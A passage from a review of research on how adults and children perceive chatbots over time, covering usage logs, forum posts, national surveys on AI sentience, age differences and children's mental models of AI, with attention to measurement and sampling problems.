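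Yet the share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40 per cent in May 2024, when OpenAI released the model GPT-4o, to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025. This measure can exaggerate the change because it also rises when people send more messages. If each message has a 2 per cent chance of being companionable, someone who sends 25 messages a month has a 40 per cent chance of sending at least one such message (1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40), and someone who sends 60 has a 70 per cent chance. A better measure is the average share of each participant's messages that treated ChatGPT as a companion, which rose more modestly, from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent. That figure is still approximate because GPT-4o classified the messages, and it matched the researchers' own judgement of the relationship in only 72 per cent of cases. The monthly averages also cover whoever was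 active at the time, so newcomers could account for some of the rise.

The findings on early habits and later change fit together fairly well. The stable wording in Zhu and colleagues' study closely resembles the human-like address that stayed flat in the donated chats, and in both studies people brought new subjects to the chatbot. The Copilot results are harder to reconcile with these, because users narrowed the range of purposes and subjects they pursued by 10 to 30 per cent over time.

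The most likely explanation is that the donated histories span more than three years, during which ChatGPT gained new abilities, including realistic spoken conversation. Participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35 per cent of voice exchanges, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. Someone could therefore settle into a habit within a week and take up a different one two years later because the product had changed.

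### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users between December 2022 and November 2025. They found that people increasingly treated ChatGPT as an ordinary product. Predictions about its future and discussions of how language models represent knowledge became much rarer. Early users often compared ChatGPT to Google Search, but later users rarely did. Among posts asking for help, the share that asked how to use ChatGPT or wanted guidance fell from 61 per cent in January 2023 to 26 per cent in November 2025, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 per cent.

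Users had evidently formed firmer expectations, but not necessarily accurate ones. A person who wrongly expects ChatGPT to remember every conversation will also complain that it is not working as expected. Dai and colleagues suggest that people had come to care more that ChatGPT works than how it works. If so, misconceptions from the early months could survive because few people discussed them any more. But people also stop asking about something once they understand it, and a count of posts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

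Over the same three years, posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT and posts about using it for therapy both became more common, with the increases starting after the release of GPT-4o. The two kinds of post seem to go with different beliefs. Whether AI is sentient also came up in 6.2 per cent of posts about attachment, 3.5 times the rate for all posts, but in only 0.8 per cent of posts about therapy, less than half the overall rate. People can evidently use ChatGPT for support without being very interested in whether it is sentient.

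These trends do not show that individuals became more attached, because new members with different interests could have produced the whole change. The 89,346 people who posted averaged about one and a half posts each, so the forum resembles a repeated cross-section much more than a panel.

### What a message says about a belief

Many beliefs about chatbots don't show up in chat logs. Someone who thinks ChatGPT looks up stored answers and someone who knows that it predicts tokens will both type "What is the capital of Peru?" Researchers can learn more from behaviour that depends on a belief, such as opening a new chat to clear an old instruction. But the user may only be copying a trick that worked for a friend.

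Users' human-like language is similarly ambiguous. Several of the My AI users in Landerberg and colleagues' study said they greeted it or were polite to it while knowing it was a chatbot. One called this "almost instinct". In the donated ChatGPT histories, roleplay was the most common subject of companion conversations, at 43 per cent. A person who writes a love scene with ChatGPT may believe it loves them or just enjoy writing love scenes. Karnam and colleagues accordingly describe this language as only potentially anthropomorphic.

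Forum posts are also skewed because people post what they think is worth posting, which is often something new or upsetting. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which companionship and other social or emotional matters made up only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages. Yet in the week after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o, at least 30 per cent of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional engagement. The contrast may mean that these uses matter a great deal to a small number of people, as Dai and colleagues argue. It also means that how often a belief appears on the forum is not a reliable measure of how common it is.

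### Who joins and who leaves

Each source also leaves out certain people, and their absence can look like an effect of experience.

| Source | Who was included | Who is missing | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Companion users with records of several chats | People who tried a companion once and gave up | A new chatbot seems human-like to more people than it would in general |
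| Landerberg and colleagues | Young adults in the researchers' own networks | Older people and other social circles | Shared attitudes to privacy may look typical |
| Hicke and Tomlinson, Copilot users | People active on at least four days, for comparisons of early and late use | People who left sooner | Quick changes of mind go unrecorded |
| Zhu and colleagues | People who agreed to share their chats and had more than three | Private or very occasional users | Enthusiasts' habits look typical |
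| Karnam and colleagues | Donors with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity | Light users and most people who gave up | Growing reliance looks more common than it is |
| Dai and colleagues | People whose posts drew at least two comments | Users with nothing they want to post | Novelty and strong feelings look more common than they are |

Dropout is especially misleading when it depends on the behaviour that researchers want to explain. Zhu and colleagues found that people who varied their wording more in their first few conversations went on using the chatbot for longer. Researchers comparing long-term users with beginners could easily mistake this initial difference for a benefit of practice. Dropout could also distort findings about beliefs, because a user who gives up on ChatGPT after discovering an invented reference disappears from the data just after learning something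 important about it.

There are also too few older people to compare with younger ones. Of the 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories, only four were 65 or older, while 57 were under 25.

Researchers could fill some of these gaps by combining logs with surveys. Karnam and colleagues already asked their donors how often and why they used chatbots. Asking the same people every few months how they think ChatGPT produces its answers would show whether their beliefs changed along with their behaviour, as long as the surveys included those who had stopped using it.

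## Repeated surveys of the public and differences between adult age groups

Surveys of the general public reach people whom chat logs and forums miss, including adults over 65, people who gave up on chatbots and people who never tried one. But most use a new sample each time, so they can't track changes in individuals.

### Belief in sentient AI since 2021

A year before ChatGPT launched, the Sentience Institute, an American non-profit research organisation, began surveying adults in the United States about sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel things such as pleasure or suffering. It surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026, and matched each sample to the national population. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) call the study longitudinal in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, but each wave has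 new respondents, so it is a repeated cross-section, not a panel.

The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that in 2021, 18 per cent of Americans thought some existing AI was sentient, compared with 17 per cent in 2026. Given the sample sizes, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the figure was also 17 per cent in late 2024, when 45 per cent said no and 38 per cent were not sure.

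Answers about specific mental capacities moved more. In *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) made 93 comparisons between the 2021 and 2023 waves and found only nine significant changes. One was a rise in mind perception, the average of four questions about current AI's mental capacities. The researchers singled out the belief that AI is capable of analytical thinking, a form of agency. More people also credited AI with emotions and feelings in 2023 than in 2021, but the Sentience Institute reports that those figures had fallen back to their 2021 levels by 2026.

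The rise just after ChatGPT's launch and the later fall may be a novelty effect, but the people who answered in 2026 were not the people who had been impressed in 2023. The questions have also barely changed since 2021, while AI has changed a great deal. Someone asked about "robots/AIs" in 2021 had never seen ChatGPT and may have thought of a voice assistant or a film. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). The 17 per cent figure could therefore have stayed steady because two changes offset each other, as the machines became more human-like and the public became harder to impress.

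Attitudes toward sentient AI changed much more than the belief that it exists. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58 per cent in 2021 to 62 per cent in 2023, 66 per cent in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2026. The share who said that sentient AI would deserve respect fell from 75 to 64 per cent. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* that the share who expect sentient machines to harm people rose from 69 to 82 per cent. These answers don't show what people think today's chatbots are. For example, someone can support a ban because they believe no AI is sentient yet and want to keep it that way.

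Attitudes toward AI can still affect whether people say it has feelings. Janet Pauketat, who leads the series, thinks people are reacting against giving moral consideration to sentient AI as if it already existed. If she is right, some respondents in 2026 may have denied that AI has feelings because they felt threatened by it rather than because they had learned anything about how it works. Social pressure may also affect their answers. Gault reports that almost 70 per cent of respondents agreed that most people important to them think AI cannot have feelings.

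### Metaphors for AI

A second American series suggests the opposite. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 people a month, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They have data for 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, with 11,790 usable metaphors in total.

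The most common comparisons were with a tool such as a calculator (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. Members of the Reddit forum for ChatGPT users also stopped comparing ChatGPT to Google Search. In both cases, the search engine comparison became rarer while companies were making chatbots more like search engines by connecting them to the web.

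To score how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate which pronoun would best replace "AI":

score = log [ *P*(he or she) ÷ *P*(it) ]

For "AI is a teacher", the score compares the model's probabilities for "He is a teacher" and "She is a teacher" with its probability for "It is a teacher". If the human pronouns had a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" had 0.2, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. Any score above zero counts as anthropomorphic. By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34 per cent over the period. The researchers also measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to lists of words about warmth and competence. Implied warmth rose by 41 per cent and implied competence fell by 8 per cent.

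The percentage changes in warmth and competence can be misleading because both scales run from −1 to 1. A rise in average warmth from 0.10 to 0.14, for example, would count as 40 per cent. The trends also rest on only 12 monthly averages, so the correlations are imprecise. The correlation between warmth and time was 0.62, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.9. The trend in anthropomorphism is more certain, with a correlation of 0.80 and a range of about 0.4 to 0.9.

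Scores for single answers can be odd. The method gave a positive warmth score to the complaint "It grinds my gears". It gave a low competence score to an answer that described a computer predicting the next word without understanding, although this was a more accurate account of how a chatbot works than most people gave. A falling competence score therefore doesn't show that people were learning about chatbots' mistakes or becoming more confused.

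### Why the two series disagree

In late 2024, the Sentience Institute gave its questionnaire to two different samples, its usual national sample and one from Prolific, and Pauketat and colleagues compared them.

| | National sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | 1,099 | 1,510 |
| Had had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
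| Thought sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Were not sure whether it exists | 38% | 25% |
| Mind perception (out of 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |

Prolific's members closely matched the national population in age and sex, but they had far more experience of AI and attributed less mind to it. Cheng and colleagues' sample therefore probably started from a lower level of belief than the country as a whole. But a sample whose results are always 5 points too low will still show a rise or fall of the right size. Using Prolific could have produced the trend only if its members were changing in a way the public was not, for instance by taking up chatbots faster. The researchers checked the gender, ethnicity, education and age of their monthly samples, but these checks would not reveal such a change.

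Timing explains more of the disagreement between the two series. The researchers began collecting metaphors in May 2023, during the Sentience Institute's second wave, and stopped a few months before the third. Both series would be right if the public warmed to AI until the middle of 2024 and cooled afterwards. This fits another of the Sentience Institute's findings, that people felt less socially connected to AI as they attributed less feeling to it.

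Timing can't explain the answers about sentience, though. In late 2024, about three months after the last metaphors were collected, the share who thought sentient AI exists was within a percentage point of its 2021 level. The most likely explanation is the difference in what was measured, since a person can compare AI to a human without believing it has a mind. One participant compared AI to a genius friend who lacks much emotional capacity, and another to the "phone a friend" option on a television quiz show, but neither comparison implies that AI feels anything. Similarly, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a warm manner shifted ratings of the chatbot as a friend about three times as much as it shifted belief that AI is really conscious.

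### Belief and frequency of use

Other researchers have asked about ChatGPT in particular. Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 adults in the United States, and two thirds attributed some degree of subjective experience to ChatGPT. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports a similar survey of 1,736 people in Poland, of whom 74 per cent attributed at least minimal consciousness to it.

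These shares are about four times the Sentience Institute's 17 per cent, largely because of how the researchers asked the question. The Polish respondents rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, so someone who thought it very unlikely could answer 5 and still count as attributing a little. Given a choice of yes, no and not sure, the same person might well choose no. In the Sentience Institute's 2024 wave, 55 per cent answered "yes" or "not sure" and so did not rule out sentient AI, which is much closer to the American two thirds. Headlines about "most people" usually refer to those who leave the possibility open rather than those who believe it.

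The Polish figure is also 7 points higher than the American one, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 13. The surveys differ in country, date and sample, so the gap is weak evidence of how Poles and Americans compare.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more experience to it. Using ChatGPT may persuade people that it has experiences. Or people who already think so may use it more, because talking to something that might understand them is more appealing than talking to a text predictor. Or some other trait may lead people both to use ChatGPT and to credit it with experience.

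Another trait can easily produce the link, as this invented example shows. Suppose that half of 1,000 people love science fiction, and that this makes them more likely to use ChatGPT often and more likely to think it has experiences. Suppose also that, among both fans and non-fans, frequent users are exactly as likely as other people to think it has experiences.

| | People | Frequent users | Share who allow ChatGPT some experience |
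|---|---|---|---|
| Love science fiction | 500 | 300 | 80% |
| Don't | 500 | 100 | 50% |

Of the 400 frequent users, 290 (240 + 50), or about 73 per cent, attribute some experience to the chatbot. Of the other 600 people, 360 (160 + 200), or 60 per cent, do. A survey without a question about science fiction would show frequent users to be about 13 percentage points more likely to hold this belief, even though use had no effect on anyone.

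Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, found that owning a robot or AI device did not predict people's moral consideration of AI in the 2021 wave. How often people read or watched stories, news and other material about AI predicted five of the six measures of moral consideration, a group that includes mind perception. Pauketat and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the two 2024 samples, in which Prolific members scored 5 points lower on mind perception than the national sample. They estimated how much each difference between the samples contributed to this gap. The Prolific members' greater consumption of material about AI should by itself have put them about 1.4 points higher than the national sample, and their greater personal experience of AI only about 0.2 points higher. They nevertheless scored lower,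 for reasons that the researchers' questions did not capture.

Those estimates are themselves correlations. Someone who already suspects that machines can feel will probably seek out more stories about them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that use can change belief, but only for a warm chatbot compared with a cold one.

The national trend gives a rough upper limit on how much chatbot use could have increased belief in sentient AI. About half of American adults used chatbots by 2026, while hardly anyone used a language-model chatbot in 2021. If use raised each user's chance of believing in sentient AI by 10 percentage points, and nothing else changed, the national share should have risen by about 5 points. The surveys are compatible with a rise of at most 2 points, which would mean an effect of about 4 points per user. But the public also grew more hostile to AI over the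 same years, which could have cancelled out a real effect of use.

### Use by adults of different ages

Pew's February 2026 survey has the clearest recent data on how chatbot use differs by age. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the following shares of all adults in each age group.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
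| Had ever used a chatbot (2024) | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Use chatbots (2026) | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Have heard a lot about them | 66% | 52% | 35% | 20% |
| Are extremely or very confident in using them | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |

The rows for confidence and daily use include people who never use a chatbot, which exaggerates the differences between younger and older users. Among all adults, those under 30 are five times as likely as those over 65 to be highly confident. Among users alone, the shares are about 47 per cent (31 ÷ 66) and 26 per cent (6 ÷ 23), so the younger group is less than twice as likely to be highly confident. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge, because people who are good at operating a device can feel that they understand it.

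Age groups also differ in how long they have been using chatbots. If nobody had stopped since 2024, nearly half of the users over 65 in 2026 would have started within the previous two years (11 of 23 percentage points), compared with about a sixth of those under 30 (11 of 66). The 2024 question counted anyone who had ever tried a chatbot, so the true share of newcomers is probably higher in every group. Comparing the beliefs of older and younger users therefore also means comparing newer users with more experienced ones. To separate age from experience, a researcher would need to compare older and younger users who started at the same time, and even then the younger users would probably have used chatbots more intensively.

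Older adults also differ in which talking machines they use. About as many people over 65 have a smart speaker (24 per cent) as use chatbots (23 per cent), whereas twice as many people under 30 use chatbots as have a smart speaker. Smart speakers may therefore have had more influence on older people's ideas about talking machines, which would fit their tendency in the Searchlight survey to think that chatbots follow programmed rules.

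People can also use a language model without choosing to. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Among adults over 65, 38 per cent say they read these summaries, and another 14 per cent are not sure whether they do. A survey that divides people into users and non-users of chatbots will count many of these readers as non-users.

### Which age groups credit AI with a mind

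Few surveys report mind attribution by age, and their results conflict. In the Polish survey, older people were slightly more sceptical that ChatGPT is conscious, though *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* describes the association as small and exploratory.

The Sentience Institute's 2024 data also suggest that younger adults attribute slightly more mind to AI when other traits are equal. Pauketat and colleagues compared the institute's two samples and estimated that the age difference should have made the Prolific sample, which was a little younger, score higher on mind perception, but only by about a quarter of a point out of 100. Because the samples barely differed in age, this estimate doesn't show how far apart a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old would be.

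Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. People aged 38 and over gave more anthropomorphic metaphors than younger people and were more likely to compare AI to a friend. Younger people more often compared it to a search engine, a mirror, a genie, an animal or a child. The older group also trusted AI more, even though their metaphors implied less competence.

The researchers suggest that older people may be more curious about AI companions and see companionship as AI's main use. Gottfried and colleagues' figures make this unlikely. Only 1 per cent of Americans over 65 and 2 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 used chatbots for companionship in 2026, compared with 7 per cent of those under 30. Some of the older participants may have meant a knowledgeable friend rather than a companion. Younger people, who use chatbots more, may also have been able to think of more specific comparisons.

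The age cutoff also matters, because a group that starts at 38 consists largely of middle-aged people. The oldest people on Prolific, a website for paid online studies, are also unlikely to resemble others their age. In 2026, 30 per cent of Americans over 65 had heard nothing at all about chatbots or did not answer the question. Few such people would have been on Prolific in 2023.

Even if the difference is real, it could be due to year of birth rather than age, and a single survey can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues' study covered 16 months, which is too short to help. The Sentience Institute's series could be more useful because the Institute has asked much the same questions for five years. Researchers could compare how answers changed across waves among people born in, for example, the 1990s and the 1950s. A fall in both groups between 2023 and 2026 would point to something that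 affected everyone, while a fall in only one would need another explanation.

A poll of a single generation can't show a difference between age groups. Futurism reported a poll by EduBirdie, a company that writes students' papers for them, in which a quarter of 2,000 respondents said that AI is already conscious. All of them were members of Generation Z (born between 1997 and 2012). The poll asked a different question from the national survey, so the gap between its result and the national 17 per cent could come entirely from the wording or from who chose to answer, rather than from young people being more credulous.

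### Young adults' use and their worries

Young adults use chatbots more than older people do and are more pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 48 per cent of those under 30 thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35 per cent of those over 65. Part of the gap exists because older people were more likely to say they weren't sure (21 per cent against 8). Among those who gave an opinion, about 52 per cent of the younger group and 44 per cent of the older group expected a negative effect. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports from Pew's later research that young adults' concern is also growing.

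This pessimism is not evidence that young people understand chatbots better or worse. A 22-year-old who worries that AI will take their job may believe that ChatGPT copies answers from a database, or may know how it predicts tokens. The worry depends on what AI can do and what employers decide, and people can form opinions about both without a theory of how AI produces text.

The surveys described in Gault's article show that AI use and hostility to AI rose over the same years. They don't show that use causes dislike, although the article's subheading is "The more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it". When individuals are compared, more frequent users can be more positive. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) describes a Gallup survey in which members of Generation Z who used AI every day were more curious, excited and hopeful about it than those who used it weekly. But the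 daily users were less excited and hopeful than daily users had been a year earlier. Young people's view of AI worsened over that year although their use of it had hardly changed.

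## Comparisons of children of different ages

National surveys rarely include anyone under 18, so most evidence about children comes from interviews in smaller studies. In studies of robots and voice assistants from before ChatGPT, younger children generally credited machines with more of a mind than older children did. It is less clear whether this holds for language models, partly because researchers have interviewed few children about them and have asked different questions.

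### Voice assistants and robots

Around 2020, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir interviewed 127 American children aged 4 to 11 for *The minds of machines* (2023). The children watched short videos of three machines: an Alexa voice assistant answering a man's questions, a Roomba robot vacuum moving around a bedroom, and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, reciting lines from a film. After each video, the researchers asked whether the machine could think, knew good from bad, had feelings, or would be hungry if it missed breakfast. A "no" scored 0, and a "yes" scored 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether the child then said "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot".

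Children gave Alexa an average score of 1.06 for mental abilities such as thinking, close to Nao's 1.19 and well above Roomba's 0.66. Nao scored highest for experiences such as hunger, pain and fear, while Alexa's and Roomba's scores did not differ reliably. Children apparently took conversation as a sign that a machine can think, but not that it has a body that can feel pain. But for Alexa, answers about getting upset correlated with answers about thinking, not with those about hunger or pain. A score that averages hunger with sadness could therefore understate how many children think a talking machine has emotions.

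Scores for mental abilities fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, or 1.1 points between ages 4 and 11. Scores for experience fell by 0.18 to 0.25 points a year, depending on the machine. This decline in experience scores can't have been steady, because at 0.18 points a year Roomba's average of 0.35 at age 7½ would reach zero before age 10. Many older children were probably already at the bottom of the scale. This may also be why the decline was steepest for Nao, whose scores had further to fall. Children of all ages judged the machines to be more like a computer than a person, to much the same degree. The younger children credited Alexa with more thought and feeling than the older ones did, even though they knew it was a machine.

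Most children objected to hitting or yelling at any of the machines, though older children objected less strongly. One 10-year-old thought yelling might break the microphone, while another thought the robot would feel sad. The researchers also described harmful events, such as Roomba running over someone's toe or Alexa making someone cry. At most 24 per cent of children thought the machine had caused the harm on purpose, but between 74 and 84 per cent thought it could have chosen not to. Children favoured this second answer until about age 10.

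An older study included adolescents. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, had 90 children each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot, Robovie, which showed them an aquarium, played a game and asked for a hug. An experimenter then put Robovie in a closet while it protested that it was scared. These are the results of interviews held afterwards, with 30 children in each age group.

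| | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 15-year-olds still treated Robovie as a mental and social being, though less so than the younger children did. The combined scores support this, but only a minority of 15-year-olds believed Robovie had feelings. Belief in its intelligence fell between ages 9 and 12, and belief in its feelings fell between 12 and 15. The two beliefs therefore seem to change at different ages, although groups of 30 are too small to date either change precisely.

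For *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, Andries and Robertson (2023) gave questionnaires to 166 Scottish children aged 8 to 11 in the autumn of 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. They also interviewed 28 children, some as young as 6. Nearly all of those who filled in the questionnaire had a smart speaker at home. When asked whether it had feelings, 28 per cent said yes, 35 per cent said no and 37 per cent said maybe. About 40 per cent of both the 8-year-olds and the 11-year-olds said no, while the 9- and 10-year-olds were most often unsure, so the answers did not show a simple decline in this belief with age.

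The children were more certain about intelligence, and 79 per cent called Alexa smart. Most trusted their speaker less than a friend, but 62 per cent of the 8-year-olds trusted it at least as much. Few told it secrets. One child saw no danger in doing so because "Friends have mouths – Alexa does not", while others feared that a secret would spread through the network to other people's Alexas. Some interviewees said their speaker remembered their name and the music they liked, and the product does store such details.

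More recently, three studies with 415 children also found that older children were more likely than younger ones to deny that a humanoid robot can have experiences (Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom, 2025).

### Whether the decline extends to language models

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline among 37 American children aged 6 to 10. The children heard a story about "SmartBot", which stood for generative AI, and a human teacher called Ms. Shelby. They watched an experimenter type requests to SmartBot, which replied with a short text about space and a picture of a dog, but they did not talk to it themselves. They then judged whether each of 128 texts and pictures came from SmartBot or Ms. Shelby, knowing that half came from each.

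The children correctly distinguished generated content from human work 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, while a comparison group of 49 adults reached 59 per cent. Children did best with pictures of objects (54 per cent) and worst with faces (43 per cent), partly because they tended to take generated content for human work. The children's accuracy did not improve with age. This task mainly tests whether people can spot generated content, which becomes harder as the generators improve, but the children's reasons also revealed a folk theory of what generators can do. One child attributed a picture of burnt corn to a camera because "the SmartBot couldn't capture all of that detail".

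About half of the children said that SmartBot could think for itself, make decisions or choose to do things. Only 22 per cent said it had feelings, and 5 per cent said it was alive. Children's age was not significantly related to how much agency or experience they attributed to it.

A study of 37 children could easily miss a real decline, however. The correlation between age and all the human-like qualities combined was −0.19, with a plausible range of about −0.5 to 0.14. Flanagan and colleagues' result for mental abilities corresponds to a correlation of about −0.46, but the ages in their sample were twice as spread out, and correlations shrink when ages are closer together. If *r* is the correlation in the wider sample and *u* is the narrower spread divided by the wider one (here 1.11 ÷ 2.27, or 0.49), then the same yearly decline with the same scatter gives

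expected correlation = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

which is about −0.25, close to what Langer and colleagues found. With 37 children, a true correlation of that size would reach statistical significance only about one time in three.

The answers about Ms. Shelby give more reason to doubt the measure. Children said yes only 54 per cent of the time on average when asked whether she was alive, had feelings, could feel offended and had friends. Perhaps some thought of her as a character in a story. Whatever the reason, questions that produce such answers about a human teacher may not reveal much about what children believe about a machine. The finding that children gave SmartBot and Ms. Shelby similar scores for agency (43 and 46 per cent) is doubtful for the same reason.

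Langer and colleagues suggest that the usual decline with age may be weaker or later for chatbots, because earlier studies concerned machines with a physical presence and chatbots have no body. *What makes children perceive or not perceive minds in generative AI?* gives this idea some support. When children could not see their conversation partner, they judged how human it was from its words and way of speaking, but appearance mattered more when they could see it. A fluent chatbot on a screen might therefore keep seeming human to older children. However, Alexa is a plain cylinder without a face or limbs, and Flanagan and colleagues found that the experiences children attributed to it declined with age about as fast as those they attributed to Roomba. A better test would present the same chatbot on a screen and inside a robot to children of a wide range of ages.

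There is some evidence that the youngest children know least about chatbots' limits. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review that groups earlier findings by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of thinking, reports that older children recognised disclaimers about what a chatbot can do, but children in the preoperational stage, roughly ages 2 to 7, did not. The review cites only two studies for this, and many children under 7 cannot read a disclaimer, so not recognising one is weak evidence of what they believe.

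### Children's explanations of how AI works

Changes with age are clearer in how children think AI solves problems. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning*, studied 106 American children in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. The children solved puzzles by working out the rule that changed one coloured grid into another, then wrote whether AI could solve such puzzles and how. The researchers sorted the answers into three mental models.

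| Mental model | What the child thinks | Example | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | AI can reason simply because it is AI | "Because they are robots" | 34 |
| Deductive | AI applies rules or knowledge it has been given | "Because AI is programmed with knowledge" | 34 |
| Inductive | AI learns patterns from data | "AI observes and trains patterns" | 38 |

The inherent model became rarer in higher grades, and nobody in grades 7 and 8 held it. The inductive model, which is closest to how language models are trained, was the most common by grade 7. The sample had only two third-graders and eight eighth-graders, so the figures for individual grades are unreliable. But chance is unlikely to explain why nobody in the top two grades held the inherent model. If those 21 children had been as likely to hold it as the whole sample, the probability that none of them would is about 3 in 10,000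 (0.68²¹).

Some of the change may be in what children write rather than what they think. A fourth-grader who wrote "Because they are robots" may have had no further explanation, or may not have felt like writing more. An older child may have learned to say that AI recognises patterns without being able to explain what that means. The children also came from a university science event, so they may know more about technology than most children.

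Younger and less informed children can produce quite detailed theories when an interviewer lets them talk. Some of Andries and Robertson's interviewees thought a person listened to each question and typed the answer. One believed somebody had recorded "every possible thing in the world" in advance, though children in another group realised this would take a long time. One girl asked how Alexa could know so much if it was only 6 years old.

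Older children can still misunderstand how these systems work. Yu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*, interviewed seven American teenagers and analysed posts on Reddit. The teenagers often thought that generative AI takes its responses directly from the internet or from a stored set of answers, two theories that are also common among adults. In the Robovie study, a hidden operator controlled the robot, but when the interviewers said another child had suggested this, 81 per cent of participants rejected the idea. The 15-year-olds were no more likely to accept it than the 9-year-olds.

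### Whether a machine feels and whether it is right

A child can stop believing that a machine has feelings and still believe everything it says, so it helps to ask about the two beliefs separately, as Andries and Robertson's results show. In their study, 35 per cent of all the children and 40 per cent of the 8-year-olds said that Alexa always gives correct information. The 11-year-olds were more likely than younger children to call Alexa smart, even though they realised that it could be wrong. A 9-year-old who helped Dangol and colleagues prepare their study said that AI "knows everything", but also designed a puzzle about starting a relationship to defeat it, because "AI doesn't know about relationships".

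Researchers sometimes combine children's trust in a chatbot's answers and their belief that it has a mind into one score. Langer and colleagues counted "always gives you correct information" as one of their four signs of agency, so a child who learned that SmartBot makes mistakes would appear to think it has less of a mind. The score could also stay the same if children came to trust its answers more but believed it made fewer choices of its own.

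Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, cite research in which older children were less influenced by human-like features than younger ones but more likely to trust information from machines. They also cite a study in which school-age children were more sceptical than adults of robots that gave wrong answers, and this scepticism increased with age. These findings are compatible if older children trust a machine by default but lose that trust more quickly when it makes a mistake.

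In one study, 115 pupils built chatbots and set sliders from 1 to 3 for qualities such as confidence (how certain the chatbot sounds) and transparency (how openly it explains its limits).

| | Grades 2–3 | Ages 10–13 | Ages 14–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 76 | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbots analysed | 44 | 58 | 17 |
| Average confidence setting | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Average transparency setting | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |

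Younger pupils preferred chatbots that sounded certain, and the oldest preferred ones that admitted their limits. A fluent chatbot can easily mislead someone who takes confidence as a sign of accuracy. But the pupils may have had other reasons for how confident they made their chatbots. Of the 34 chatbots that 10- to 13-year-olds built for hobbies, 10 were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil turned up the confidence on such a chatbot because it would be wrong. Another pupil, who had designed one of their two chatbots to mislead, called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do".

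These pupils were not mistaken about accuracy, since they had arranged the errors themselves. They used "trustworthy" to mean that a chatbot follows its design, while the oldest pupils more often connected the word with openness about uncertainty. Researchers who ask children of different ages whether a chatbot is trustworthy could therefore mistake a difference in vocabulary for a difference in trust. They could avoid this problem by asking whether the chatbot's next answer will be correct.

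The differences between the groups may not be due to age. The youngest pupils attended a summer school, the middle group a two-day camp and the oldest a weekly online course, and the youngest used a different version of the software. The 24 pupils in the middle group made 58 chatbots between them, so comparing chatbots as if each had a different maker exaggerates how certain the results are.

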